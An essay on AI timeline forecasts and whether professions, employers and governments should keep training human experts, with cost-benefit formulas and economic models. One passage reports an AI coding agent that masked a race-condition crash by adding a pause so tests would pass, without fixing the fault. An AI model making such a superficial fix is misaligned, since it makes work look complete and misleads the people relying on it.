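Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It defines AGI as AI that anyone can buy and that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals at their 2025 level on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The AI must also cost no more than five times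 as much as a person.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Because the definition of AGI covers every such occupation, AI could surpass lawyers or radiologists much earlier.

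The wording of the question can also move a forecast by decades. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An AI that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

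### The forecasts of November 2026

The newest forecasts give much shorter timelines. On November 5, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, published an investigation of Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who include Kokotajlo, belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they used METR's figures to calculate that AI's contribution alone was raising the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its past rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%.

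All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the forecast that Ord reproduced, Kokotajlo had given roughly the same event a 28% chance of happening by January 2029. These forecasts had already moved once that year, in April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

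Other forecasters reacted strongly to METR's findings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that extrapolating the trend gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that there are many skeptics.

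The evidence has weaknesses. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful from the public version, and METR's speedup estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier post by the same group, explains that the forecasts also assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. Anyone planning a career has to allow for the chance that governments or companies slow development down, as Lifland and colleagues are urging them to do.

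For law and medicine, the most important objection comes from *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats experts in every other field. That step may require data that is slow to collect, such as the long-term results of medical or legal advice. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks an explosion in AI's abilities is far from inevitable because a shortage of computing power could hold it back.

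Forecasters who expected slow progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. A proof made with AI settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

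These misses don't refute every long timeline. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out, a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they are good evidence of human-level ability. After this autumn, it seems unreasonable to rule out either that AI will overtake most desk professions by 2032 or that some senior experts will still be ahead in 2045.

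### From overtaking to wide use

AI could overtake lawyers in 2032 and still do only a small part of their work in 2040, because clients, courts and insurers take time to change. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. He sees no large effects on employment or economic output yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a product on the market at a limited price, so it is closer to wide use than Kokotajlo's event.

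AI may also be less useful in real work than it looks in tests. Forecasters often measure progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, in hours of human work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares lengths projected from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the companies' figures are a better guide to professional work, AI will both overtake experts and come into wide use later.

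### What it is worth to train one expert

A short calculation shows how much the date matters. Suppose a profession is deciding whether to train one more person, who would train for *T* years and then work as a senior for *L* years. Until AI overtakes the field, her senior work is worth *v* a year more than what she would have produced in another job. Her training costs *c* a year, including the income she gives up, minus the value of her work as a junior. Future gains and costs count for less today, at a discount rate *r*.

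Let λ be the chance per year that AI overtakes the field, assumed to be constant, and let ρ be her residual value. The probability that AI has not overtaken the field after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*). Her expected value in year *t* is

*v* [(1 − ρ) e^(−λ*t*) + ρ]

because she is worth *v* if AI is still behind and ρ*v* if it isn't. Multiplying this by e^(−*rt*), to convert it into today's value, and adding up her whole senior career gives

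benefit = *v* [(1 − ρ) *A* + ρ*B*]

*A* = (e^(−(*r* + λ)*T*) − e^(−(*r* + λ)(*T* + *L*))) / (*r* + λ)

*B* is the same expression with λ = 0, so it measures a career that AI never disturbs. The cost of the training is

cost = *c* (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

Suppose training takes 10 years, a senior career lasts 30, the discount rate is 3% and a year of training costs half of *v*, the value of a year of senior work. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real profession. The training then costs 4.32*v*, and the career is worth 14.65*v* if AI never overtakes the expert.

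| Median time until AI overtakes the field | Chance per year | Chance that experts are still ahead when training ends | Benefit if ρ = 0 | Residual value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9% | 25% | 1.09*v* | 0.24 |
| 12 years | 5.6% | 56% | 4.40*v* | 0 |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 79% | 8.82*v* | 0 |

If the median estimate for when AI will surpass human experts is five years away, and training has no residual value after that, training returns about a quarter of its cost. It breaks even at a median of 11.8 years and returns twice its cost at 30. So two people who disagree only about the timeline can reach opposite conclusions that are each correct given their assumptions.

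Training someone with no residual value is worthwhile if the chance that experts are still ahead of AI, averaged over her career with later years counting for less, is at least 29% (4.32 / 14.65). The exact shape of the forecast doesn't otherwise matter. Even if AI were certain to overtake the field before she qualified, her training would be worthwhile as long as she kept 29% of her value.

The length of training matters about as much as the forecast. A doctor who goes straight from medical school into radiology needs only about five more years. If the median forecast is five years and the other inputs are unchanged, that training costs 2.32*v* and returns 2.54*v*, even with no residual value. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% raises the threshold for ten years of training from 29% to 58%.

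### What changes with real forecasts

Forecasters tend to put a lot of probability on the next few years and leave a long tail, so a constant yearly chance, though convenient, doesn't fit their beliefs. Kokotajlo's forecast in Ord's essay left a 24% chance that AI would still fall short in January 2037, about when someone who starts training now would finish, and a 10% chance that it still would about 25 years from now. A constant yearly chance with the same four-year median leaves only 1.3% after 25 years.

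The table below treats each forecast as a forecast of when AI will surpass human experts in one profession, and connects the published points with smooth curves or straight lines. The results are rough, and the original forecasts are for different events.

| Forecast | Chance that AI still falls short in 2037 | Benefit if ρ = 0 (cost is 4.32*v*) | Residual value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
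| Kokotajlo, before November 2026 | 24% | 1.5*v* to 2.1*v* | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| Ord | Just over half | 5*v* to 6*v* | 0 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | A little over 80% | About 9*v* | 0 |

If Kokotajlo's forecast had the same median but no long tail, the benefit of training would be only 0.64*v*, so the tail at least doubles it. Even with the tail, the benefit doesn't cover the cost unless the expert keeps about a fifth of her value after AI surpasses her. The November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues would reduce the benefit further, but the fraction she would need to keep can't exceed 0.29.

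A trainee can also stop once AI overtakes the field, but the formula counts all ten years of training even if that happens in the third. If she stops as soon as it happens, the expected cost falls from 4.32*v* to 3.33*v* with a twelve-year median, and the median needed to break even falls from 11.8 years to about 9. To stop then, she has to know that AI has overtaken the field, which may take years to establish in a field like law. She also needs other work she can do with incomplete training.

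Slow adoption also raises the value of training. If people keep using human experts for *D* years after AI has become better, and *D* does not exceed the length of the training, the benefit without residual value grows by a factor of e^(λ*D*). With a five-year median, a ten-year delay multiplies that benefit by four, to 4.37*v*, which just covers the cost. A deliberate slowdown of AI development that pushed the overtaking date back by ten years would have the same effect. But part of this value exists only because patients and clients get worse service than AI could provide, and a country might prefer to adopt the AI sooner and train fewer people.

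The value of one more expert also depends on how many others there are. A profession's thousandth surgeon shortens the waiting list, while its tenth may be the only one in the region who can operate on a child's heart. Suppose that halving the number of experts doubles the value of adding one. With a five-year median and no residual value, training would then be worthwhile only while the profession had less than about a quarter of its usual number (1.09 / 4.32). With Kokotajlo's long tail, the threshold would be between a third and a half. The right response to short timelines may therefore be to train fewer people, even when the formula for a single expert implies training nobody. Scarcity develops slowly, though. If 5% of seniors leave each year and nobody replaces them, it takes 27 years for their number to fall to a quarter.

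The break-even point also depends heavily on whose costs are counted. A student doctor pays tuition and gives up years of income, neither of which appears in a hospital's budget. If the hospital bore only 0.2*v* a year and compared that with the full benefit, it would consider training worthwhile at a median of a little over six years. Counting the whole 0.5*v* raises the break-even median to nearly twelve years.

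### Whether training can resume after a pause

Someone who is unsure when AI will surpass human experts may want to pause training for a few years and see what happens. American programs offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. If that many people entered every year and each worked for 35 years, the country would have 1,208 × 35 = 42,280 radiologists. A five-year pause would remove 6,040 of them, or 14%. Radiology has only recently reached this intake, so the real workforce is probably smaller and the missing share would be larger.

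The shortage would come late and last for decades. Suppose the pause ran from 2027 to 2031. The first missing class would have qualified in 2032 and the last in 2036, so hospitals would hardly notice until the pause was over. The gap would then stay at about 6,000 until 2067, when the first missing class would have begun to retire. To close it in ten years, programs would have to admit about 600 extra residents a year, 50% more than normal, and have enough teachers and cases to train them. Halving the intake for five years instead would leave a gap of about 3,000 and keep every program open.

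A pause in training can also mislead students about future demand. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) discusses older economic models in which too many students choose a profession because it pays well today, then qualify years later to find too few jobs. Pay falls, students stay away and a shortage follows. Economists call this a cobweb cycle. After a five-year pause in training radiologists, pay might be highest in the late 2030s and attract students who would qualify in the late 2040s. If AI has overtaken radiologists by then, those students will have trained for jobs that are disappearing.

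If AI hasn't overtaken doctors, the pause will have done limited harm. A 14% shortage means longer waits and overworked doctors, and hospitals could reduce it by hiring from abroad. A profession that stopped training people for thirty years, however, would have almost nobody left to teach new entrants.

### How professions lose and rebuild knowledge

The best-known warning about halting expert training comes from nuclear weapons design. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, draws on interviews with American weapons designers. The designers had equations, records and powerful computer programs, but they also relied on judgment, for example about whether a small change to a tested design would matter. They had built up that judgment by predicting the results of explosions and then seeing them.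 The United States stopped testing in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers retired without successors who had learned the same way, part of the skill could disappear, and later designers would have to reinvent it.

They also cited the history of the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American design from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it, but both countries still needed years to build their own. Written knowledge helped them but did not replace practice.

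MacKenzie and Spinardi mostly warned about a future loss, but a smaller one did happen in the same field. American plants stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 warhead, around the end of the 1980s. When the government needed more of it in the 2000s, few records of the process existed and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, according to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office. The government spent an extra $69 million before it could make the material again.

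Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained in 2009 that the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed. Modern suppliers purified the ingredients better, so the new batches failed. The people who made the first batches hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down or told an apprentice.

The Fogbank case supports both sides. An AI that had studied every surviving document would probably have repeated the engineers' mistake. But the engineers recovered the knowledge by running experiments, and AI could have helped them run more. A profession that can test its ideas in weeks can rebuild lost skill fairly quickly, but a law firm that has forgotten how to plan a ten-year patent dispute can't, because it would take years to find out whether a plan worked.

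AI could also preserve much more than old manuals. A firm could record its partners' drafts, corrections and conversations with clients, and an AI could use them to teach. Peterson cites evidence that AI can be a good teacher. An older review found computer tutors were already nearly as effective as one-on-one human tutoring, and some recent trials found gains in mathematics and English equivalent to one or two years of ordinary schooling. But other studies he cites found that people who rely on AI learn less deeply and do worse when they lose access to it.

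AI may be most useful for teaching the skills it could most easily replace at work. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help teach various skills, and used a language model to rank the same skills by how easily AI would replace them at work. Across 90 skills, the two rankings tended to agree, with a correlation of 0.38. This is a small pilot study and one of the rankings relies on a language model's guesses, but the result is plausible because skills with clear rules and checkable answers are easier for machines both to teach and to perform.

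A profession would want to resume training mainly if AI had turned out worse than expected. In that case, the AI available to teach would also fall short of senior experts. It could still teach beginners a lot, since a good teacher doesn't have to be the best practitioner, but people would have to teach the judgment it lacked. If the profession resumed training because it had lost access to the AI, it would have lost the AI teacher too. Keeping some human teachers therefore protects against more kinds of failure than keeping good records does.

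### Hedging

To *hedge* is to accept a smaller loss in the likely case to avoid a larger one in a less likely case, as people do when they insure a house against fire. Ord wants governments to hedge more against AI arriving early, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than hedging against it. Professions that accept short timelines need the opposite hedge, against AI arriving late.

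Ord points out that broad uncertainty about AI timelines doesn't justify picking a convenient date from the range, and that waiting for certainty means acting too late. Both points apply to training, because a hospital in effect assumes a late date if it carries on as usual and an early one if it stops training until the timeline is clearer.

In the earlier example of a profession with 1,000 seniors, 300 do work that can't wait. Suppose each of those 300 is worth 3*v* a year until AI overtakes the field, and each of the others is worth *v*. Under Kokotajlo's forecast from Ord's essay, and ignoring any residual value, training someone for the urgent work returns 4.4*v* to 6.3*v*, which is more than the cost of 4.32*v*. Training someone for the other work returns only 1.5*v* to 2.1*v*. The best plan is therefore to keep only enough trainees for the urgent work, which means 15 a year instead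 of 50.

On this forecast, there is a 76% chance that the first of those 15 will qualify after AI has overtaken them. Each class costs about 65*v* in today's money, against 216*v* for a class of 50. The profession pays for these classes because in the remaining 24% of cases it would otherwise run out of people for work that can't wait. If somebody believes the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, they should keep training all 50.

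A profession can design a hedge with smaller losses than this. Trainees can spend their first years on subjects that several careers use, so that less of their training is wasted if they have to leave. Programs can shrink instead of closing, since a program with three residents can expand much sooner than one that has to find teachers and win accreditation again. Peterson's model also suggests that if AI mainly replaces people with intermediate skill, it is better to teach many people the basics and a few people to an advanced level than to bring everyone halfway.

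The main objection to hedging is that the money has better uses if timelines are short. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to make superhuman AI researchers safe. If they're right, a dollar spent in 2027 on preventing a disaster could be worth far more than one spent training a surgeon who will qualify in 2037. Ord also thinks work on AI safety and governance is more valuable today because it gets less attention now than it will later.

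Under the formula, if the same money would do twice as much good elsewhere, training has to return twice its cost, and the average chance that experts are still ahead of AI has to reach 59% instead of 29%. Forecasts from the institute's experts imply about 62%, which is just enough to justify training. Ord's forecast implies at most 40%, which is too low except for urgent work or for people who would keep a good part of their value once AI is ahead.

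But Ord also warns against giving up on everything that takes years. He sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Training an expert keeps less of its expected value than the book, at most about 40% on Ord's forecast, because it takes ten years and is worthwhile only if a long career follows.

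The objection also assumes that the money saved would go to the better use. If a hospital closes its residency program, the savings will probably pay for scanners or reduce a deficit rather than fund AI safety. The objection is much stronger for a talented graduate who expects AI to overtake doctors by 2030 and has an offer to work on AI safety now. If her forecast is right, her time is worth more in that job than in medical training.

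## Why trainees, employers and governments answer differently

A graduate who turns down medical school to work on AI safety is deciding how to use years of her own life. A hospital or a health ministry can share her forecast about AI and still want her to become a doctor, because it puts different things into her training and gets different things out of it.

### One career and no insurance

Suppose a student will earn $2 million over her life if she takes a job now. If she trains as a surgeon instead, she will earn $4 million if AI overtakes surgeons late, but $1 million if it overtakes them early and she has to start again. She and the ministry that funds the training both think there is a 40% chance that it will happen late. Training therefore raises her expected earnings to $2.2 million (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1). The ministry wants her to train because it funds hundreds of students and looks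 at their total earnings. But she can't average her earnings with anyone else's. If halving her income would hurt her as much as doubling it would help, she should refuse, because she would need at least a 50% chance that AI overtakes surgeons late.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, tells people to take this risk seriously. The charity's article *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, the online version of a chapter in Todd's 2026 book, calls eight years in medical school "a much riskier proposition today". Todd prefers skills that are useful in many jobs and take little time to learn relative to their value, such as management or using AI to solve real problems.

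The chapter also describes an Epoch AI model that gives students a reason to hurry. If AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s, average wages in the model rise tenfold until about 2037 and then fall to zero. Someone who starts ten years of training now would miss most of the high wages and qualify around the time they collapse. But if people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising, and training for one of those tasks would have been a good choice.

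In *How not to lose your job to AI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), Todd doesn't object to a year or two of training and thinks most students should finish college. He also thinks longer programs can still make sense for people who expect slower AI progress, have no good alternative or can do useful work while they study.

The last exception covers many doctoral students. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, an online post, calls it "badly wrong" to treat a doctorate as a delay of several years before work begins. It is more like an entry-level research job, although the first year or two of an American program often includes many classes. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* tells young AI safety researchers that they can also leave a program, while *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* warns that a doctorate commits people for three to seven years. Fore, who reported Tarifi's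 advice against long degrees, also describes a doctoral student in Chicago who left early for a job with a "high six-figure" salary. The department head saw no reason to keep such students.

The value of the right to leave depends on what a student leaves with. A doctoral student in computer science who leaves after three years has research experience that employers want, while a medical student who leaves at the same point has paid tuition and can't practice. Residents are closer to doctoral students, because they earn a salary and treat patients. Starting medical school in 2027 is therefore much riskier than starting a residency, even apart from the extra years of training.

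### Why firms don't pay for portable skills

A law firm can spread its risk over many graduates, but any of them can resign. The economist Gary Becker worked out the consequences in 1962. Suppose a firm loses $200,000 on a graduate over her first four years, and her work is then worth $400,000 a year to any firm in the city. Rivals will bid her pay up to about $400,000, so the firm can't recover its loss by paying her less. It will train her only if she covers the cost herself, normally by accepting low pay while she learns. In a passage quoted by Singh and colleagues, Becker concluded that trainees bear "the cost as well as the return from general training".

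Firms could accept the risk of rivals hiring away the juniors they trained as long as those juniors did useful work. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano writes that a law firm could bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, that is at least $800,000, enough to pay for her salary and a good deal of teaching. If AI does the review, the firm has to pay for the teaching some other way, and a rival can still hire her afterwards.

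Employers may not have noticed how little they used to pay for training. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, estimates for an example team that workers themselves had financed 93% of the cost of building the skills that AI now replaces. She also expects the burden of training to change form. Juniors can become senior only by practicing on work the AI doesn't cover, which is usually the work clients least want to give a beginner, so the firm would get worse results on its hardest cases while juniors learn.

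Catrinescu's model also shows why managers might put this off. In her main scenario, a firm that lets its supply of seniors run down loses no output until 2032. The loss reaches 1.5% of its tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The managers in the model look three years ahead, so in 2026 they see only the savings. The dates depend on assumptions about how fast AI takes over senior work, which nobody has measured. But a long gap between the savings and the loss is plausible for any profession that takes a long time to train people.

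Becker's result has exceptions too. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, cited by Singh and colleagues, showed in 1999 that firms will pay for portable training if skill raises output more than it raises pay. If training adds $100,000 a year to a lawyer's output but only $60,000 to her best outside offer, the firm keeps up to $40,000 for every year she stays. Firms also have a reason to teach skills that are useless elsewhere, such as knowing one client's history. Friebel and colleagues extended their model to cover this case. In it, people promoted from inside are more productive than outsiders, so firms fill all their senior posts from within. A firm whose supply of juniors breaks down loses value because it can't hire replacements.

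### When a career can still pay for itself

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when a firm will still profit from training a beginner. Their *expertise leverage ratio* is the output of a fully trained person using AI divided by the output of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number *e*, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

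Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that, in the model, the beginner works in exchange for training because she has no money to pay for it and can't credibly promise to pay later. The senior therefore has a reason to prolong the training.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Let *Y* be a trained person's yearly output, *T* the years of training and *r* the discount rate, and suppose the firm keeps everything the junior produces until she finishes. She can leave at any time and live on what she has already learned. If she leaves after *t* years with output *X*, she earns *X* a year from then on. If she stays, she earns *Y* a year, but only after another *T* − *t* years. To keep her, the firm can't teach her more than the level at which the two are worth the same:

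*X* = *Y* e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))

So her output starts at *Y* e^(−*rT*) and grows at the discount rate. This means that each year of her work is worth the same in today's money, and the whole training is worth

*T* × *Y* e^(−*rT*)

to the firm. A longer training gives the firm more years of work, but she has to start from a lower level. The product is largest when *T* = 1/*r*, and her starting output is then *Y*/*e*, or 37% of a trained person's. The firm teaches her that first 37% right away and gets nothing for it.

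AI raises the level at which a junior becomes useful, because nobody will pay for work the AI does better. If the AI's output is below *Y*/*e*, the firm loses nothing, since it would have given that knowledge away anyway. If it is above *Y*/*e*, the firm has to give away more and has less left to sell. With a discount rate of 10%, the figures look like this:

| AI's yearly output alone | Trained person's yearly output | Ratio | Years of training | Worth to the firm |
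|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $300,000 | – | 10 | $1.10 million |
| $60,000 | $300,000 | 5 | 10 | $1.10 million |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | 1.5 | 4.1 | $0.81 million |
| $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 | $0.46 million |
| $200,000 | $450,000 | 2.25 | 8.1 | $1.62 million |

If teaching and supervising her costs $900,000 in total, the firm trains her in the first two cases and refuses in the next two. In the last case, AI has also made the trained person more productive, so training pays better than before even though the ratio is below *e*. A ratio above *e* is therefore enough to keep training profitable, but training can also be profitable at a lower ratio. Rayo described this to Kellogg Insight as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

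The simplified version probably overstates how much juniors are worth to a firm. It counts all the output of a junior who is barely better than the AI, but a firm that can get nearly the same work from AI for free would count only the difference. Counting only the difference, a ratio of exactly *e* would make training 37% less profitable than before, unless AI had also raised the ceiling.

Even so, the model implies that firms could stop training experts once AI alone produces 37% of what a trained expert does, possibly many years before it overtakes her. Society could still need newly trained experts for decades after that. Firms could make this choice without holding any view about AI timelines.

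Friebel and colleagues get a milder result than Garicano and Rayo, mainly because their juniors always produce something and learn by producing it. A firm in their basic model can hire any mix of juniors and seniors each year, so its hiring this year doesn't affect its own profits in later years. Wages, rather than planning by firms, regulate the supply of seniors. Juniors accept less than they could earn elsewhere because they may become seniors, and when seniors run short, firms go back to hiring juniors. Garicano and Rayo study a single junior who works in exchange for training, and if AI makes her work worthless, that arrangement can end permanently.

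A government would want to know which model is closer to the truth. If the hiring freeze will end by itself, a few years of support would be enough, but if graduates can no longer get training by accepting low pay, the funding would need to be permanent. One sign of the second problem would be law firms turning away graduates who are willing to work for very little.

### Pairing juniors with senior engineers

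Some employers want to train juniors anyway. Microsoft executives Russinovich and Hanselman argue in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* that software companies must keep hiring beginners and accept that these hires will reduce capacity at first. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes the article as a peer-reviewed opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*.

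In one reported case, a program crashed because two of its parts sometimes ran in the wrong order. An AI agent tried to fix it by adding a short pause, which can hide such a fault but doesn't remove it. If the crash stopped showing up in tests, a beginner might well accept the change. An engineer who understood the timing could see what was wrong, and when challenged, the agent said its reasoning had been flawed.

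Russinovich and Hanselman borrow an idea from nursing to produce more such engineers. An experienced engineer, called a preceptor, would take three to five beginners into a real product team for at least a year. The beginners would help direct the AI and ask why its output fails. They would have to answer questions from their coding assistant before it generated anything, and the preceptor could read the logs to see what they had misunderstood.

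Mentoring beginners need not occupy many senior engineers. A company with 1,000 of them that loses 5% a year needs about 50 beginners annually to replace those who leave, and 10 to 17 preceptors for a one-year program. But becoming a senior engineer takes more than a year. If beginners needed the same attention for five years, the company would need 50 to 83 preceptors, up to a twelfth of its senior staff, and would be paying 250 people who produce little.

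The proposal doesn't explain why a company would pay to train engineers when it could wait and hire engineers trained elsewhere. A company that hires only seniors has lower costs in the meantime, so one that does the right thing by training juniors may lose out to competitors. But if every company reasons this way, there will be no trained engineers left to hire.

LeadDev's partial answer is that companies should see mentoring as a way to keep talented people. The model of Singh and colleagues gives this some support, but not in a way that helps beginners much. In the model, two identical firms pay standard wages and can't outbid each other, so workers choose the firm where they will learn more. Large American law firms come fairly close to this setup, since they mostly pay lawyers of the same class year the same salary.

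A firm whose workers can't leave invests most in its least skilled people, because it wants them to be useful when the AI fails. If workers can leave, the firm also has to attract them, and extra skill is worth most to those who are already nearly as good as the AI. Involving these workers in the AI's work also makes the output only slightly worse. Investment can therefore shift from the least skilled workers to the most skilled ones still below the AI's level. A law firm, for example, might invest more in training sixth-year lawyers and less in training graduates.

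The result depends on how much workers care about learning. If they hardly respond to it, Becker's prediction holds and firms invest less than they would if nobody could leave. In some cases, one firm trains people and the other hires from the shared pool, even though the two started out identical.

Companies could also stop people from leaving. Kellogg Insight mentions contracts under which trainees repay the firm by working for lower pay after they finish. This would make training profitable again, but it would also keep people in jobs where they may be less useful. A trainee who owes a fixed sum would still owe it if AI made her profession obsolete.

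### What a government would be buying

A reserve of experts is worth more to a country than to any one employer. Suppose ten hospitals share a region, and keeping enough surgeons in practice for a long AI outage costs $10 million a year. The reserve prevents an average of $30 million of harm a year, spread evenly over the ten hospitals' patients. A hospital that paid for the whole reserve would spend $10 million to spare its own patients $3 million of harm. Each hospital would do better to refuse, even though the reserve would bring the region a net gain of $20 million a year.

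Professions could organize training themselves, for example by requiring every large law firm to take a minimum number of trainees. But senior lawyers earn more when there are few new ones, so their associations have a financial interest in limiting how many people are trained.

The most direct way for a government to support training is to pay for places. In the United States, Medicare already funds many residencies. *Why 2026 Is Actually the Best Time to Become a Doctor*, from Med School Insiders, a company that advises applicants, reports that since 2021 Congress has added places for the first time since the late 1990s, and that a bill would add 14,000 more over seven years. If a place costs $150,000 a year, a rough guess, all 14,000 would cost $2.1 billion a year. With four-year residencies, they would produce about 3,500 doctors a year. The bill is meant to address today's shortage,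 but it would also serve as a hedge against AI arriving late.

According to Silicon Continent, Singapore's SkillsFuture program refunds employers up to 90% of wage costs when they provide certified training in judgment. This addresses Becker's problem, because a firm that has paid only a tenth of a trainee's wages loses little when she resigns. But the firm also has little reason to care whether she learns anything, so the program relies heavily on certification to ensure that she does.

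A government that only counts training places can miss a decline in what trainees learn. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents a model in which AI changes what the next generation learns even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, because it changes which experts beginners work for. If the best surgeons prefer working with AI to working with trainees, a ministry could fill every training place and still get worse surgeons. Paying good surgeons to teach might help more than funding extra places.

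Practice requirements like those for reactor operators apply to every employer, so none can gain an advantage by providing less practice. But hospitals could meet a similar rule for years with the experts they already have, so it would create few places for beginners until those experts retired.

An employer that invests in a simulator keeps it even if a rival hires away the trainee. Competing firms could also share a simulator, much as Garicano suggests they share training costs through industry consortia. Catalini and colleagues describe the change for trainees as a move from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice". They are optimistic that cheap AI-run practice will make talent matter more and access to good jobs matter less. This seems likely for people whom top firms would never have hired, but anyone who has to earn a living while practicing will find paying to practice harder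 than an apprenticeship.

A levy on employers could pay for any of these. Britain charges large employers 0.5% of payroll, which they can spend on apprenticeships. Suppose a profession has 1,000 seniors who each earn £100,000, and a trainee costs £50,000 a year after subtracting the value of her work. A 0.5% levy would raise £500,000 a year, enough for 10 trainees. The reserve worked out earlier, with about 150 people in training, would cost £7.5 million a year, or 7.5% of payroll. If AI then allowed employers to cut the 1,000 seniors to 300, the same reserve would cost 25% of payroll. A levy on AI spending would raise more as payroll shrank, but it would also discourage hospitals from buying AI that helps patients.

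| Option | Cost where known | Who loses if AI makes the career obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded places | Up to 90% of wages in Singapore | Taxpayers, and trainees who lose years |
| Practice requirements | About 11% of an expert's time under the rules for reactor operators | Employers and their customers |
| Simulators | No reliable figure for senior judgment | Whoever bought them, and trainees who gave up pay |
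| Payroll levy | 0.5% in Britain; 7.5% or more in the example | Employers, and trainees who lose years |
| Repayment contracts | Several years of lower pay | Trainees, unless repayment depends on what they earn |

Rayo thinks universities may be able to solve part of the problem by teaching general principles well enough that graduates start above the AI's level. That would shift the cost to students and taxpayers. Universities would also have to keep up with the AI, and nobody designing a course in 2027 can predict what level the AI will have reached when the students graduate in 2031.

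### Who should bear the risk

The strongest objection to public funding is that the state would be paying young people to enter careers that may vanish. On Kokotajlo's forecast from before November, there is about a three-in-four chance that someone who starts ten years of training now will qualify after AI has overtaken the field. A funded place can also look like an official promise that the career has a future, so a ministry that funds places should publish the forecast behind its decision.

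If trainees had to bear the risk, the surgeon in the first example would refuse to train, although training her is a good bet on average. Those who accepted would more often be people whose families could support them if their careers failed. Some would still leave the risk with trainees, since adults are free to choose risky careers and nobody compensates failed actors. But a country that wants a reserve of experts is asking trainees to take the risk for other people's benefit. It asks the same of military reservists, and it pays them whether or not there is a war.

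A government can reduce the risk more cheaply by insuring trainees than by paying all of them more. To persuade the surgeon with a grant, it would have to give her about $216,000 whatever happens. It could instead promise her $260,000 only if AI arrives early, which has a 60% chance of happening, so the promise would cost $156,000 on average. Because it may be hard to establish when AI overtakes surgeons, the payment could depend on surgeons' pay falling below a set level, which a statistics office can measure.

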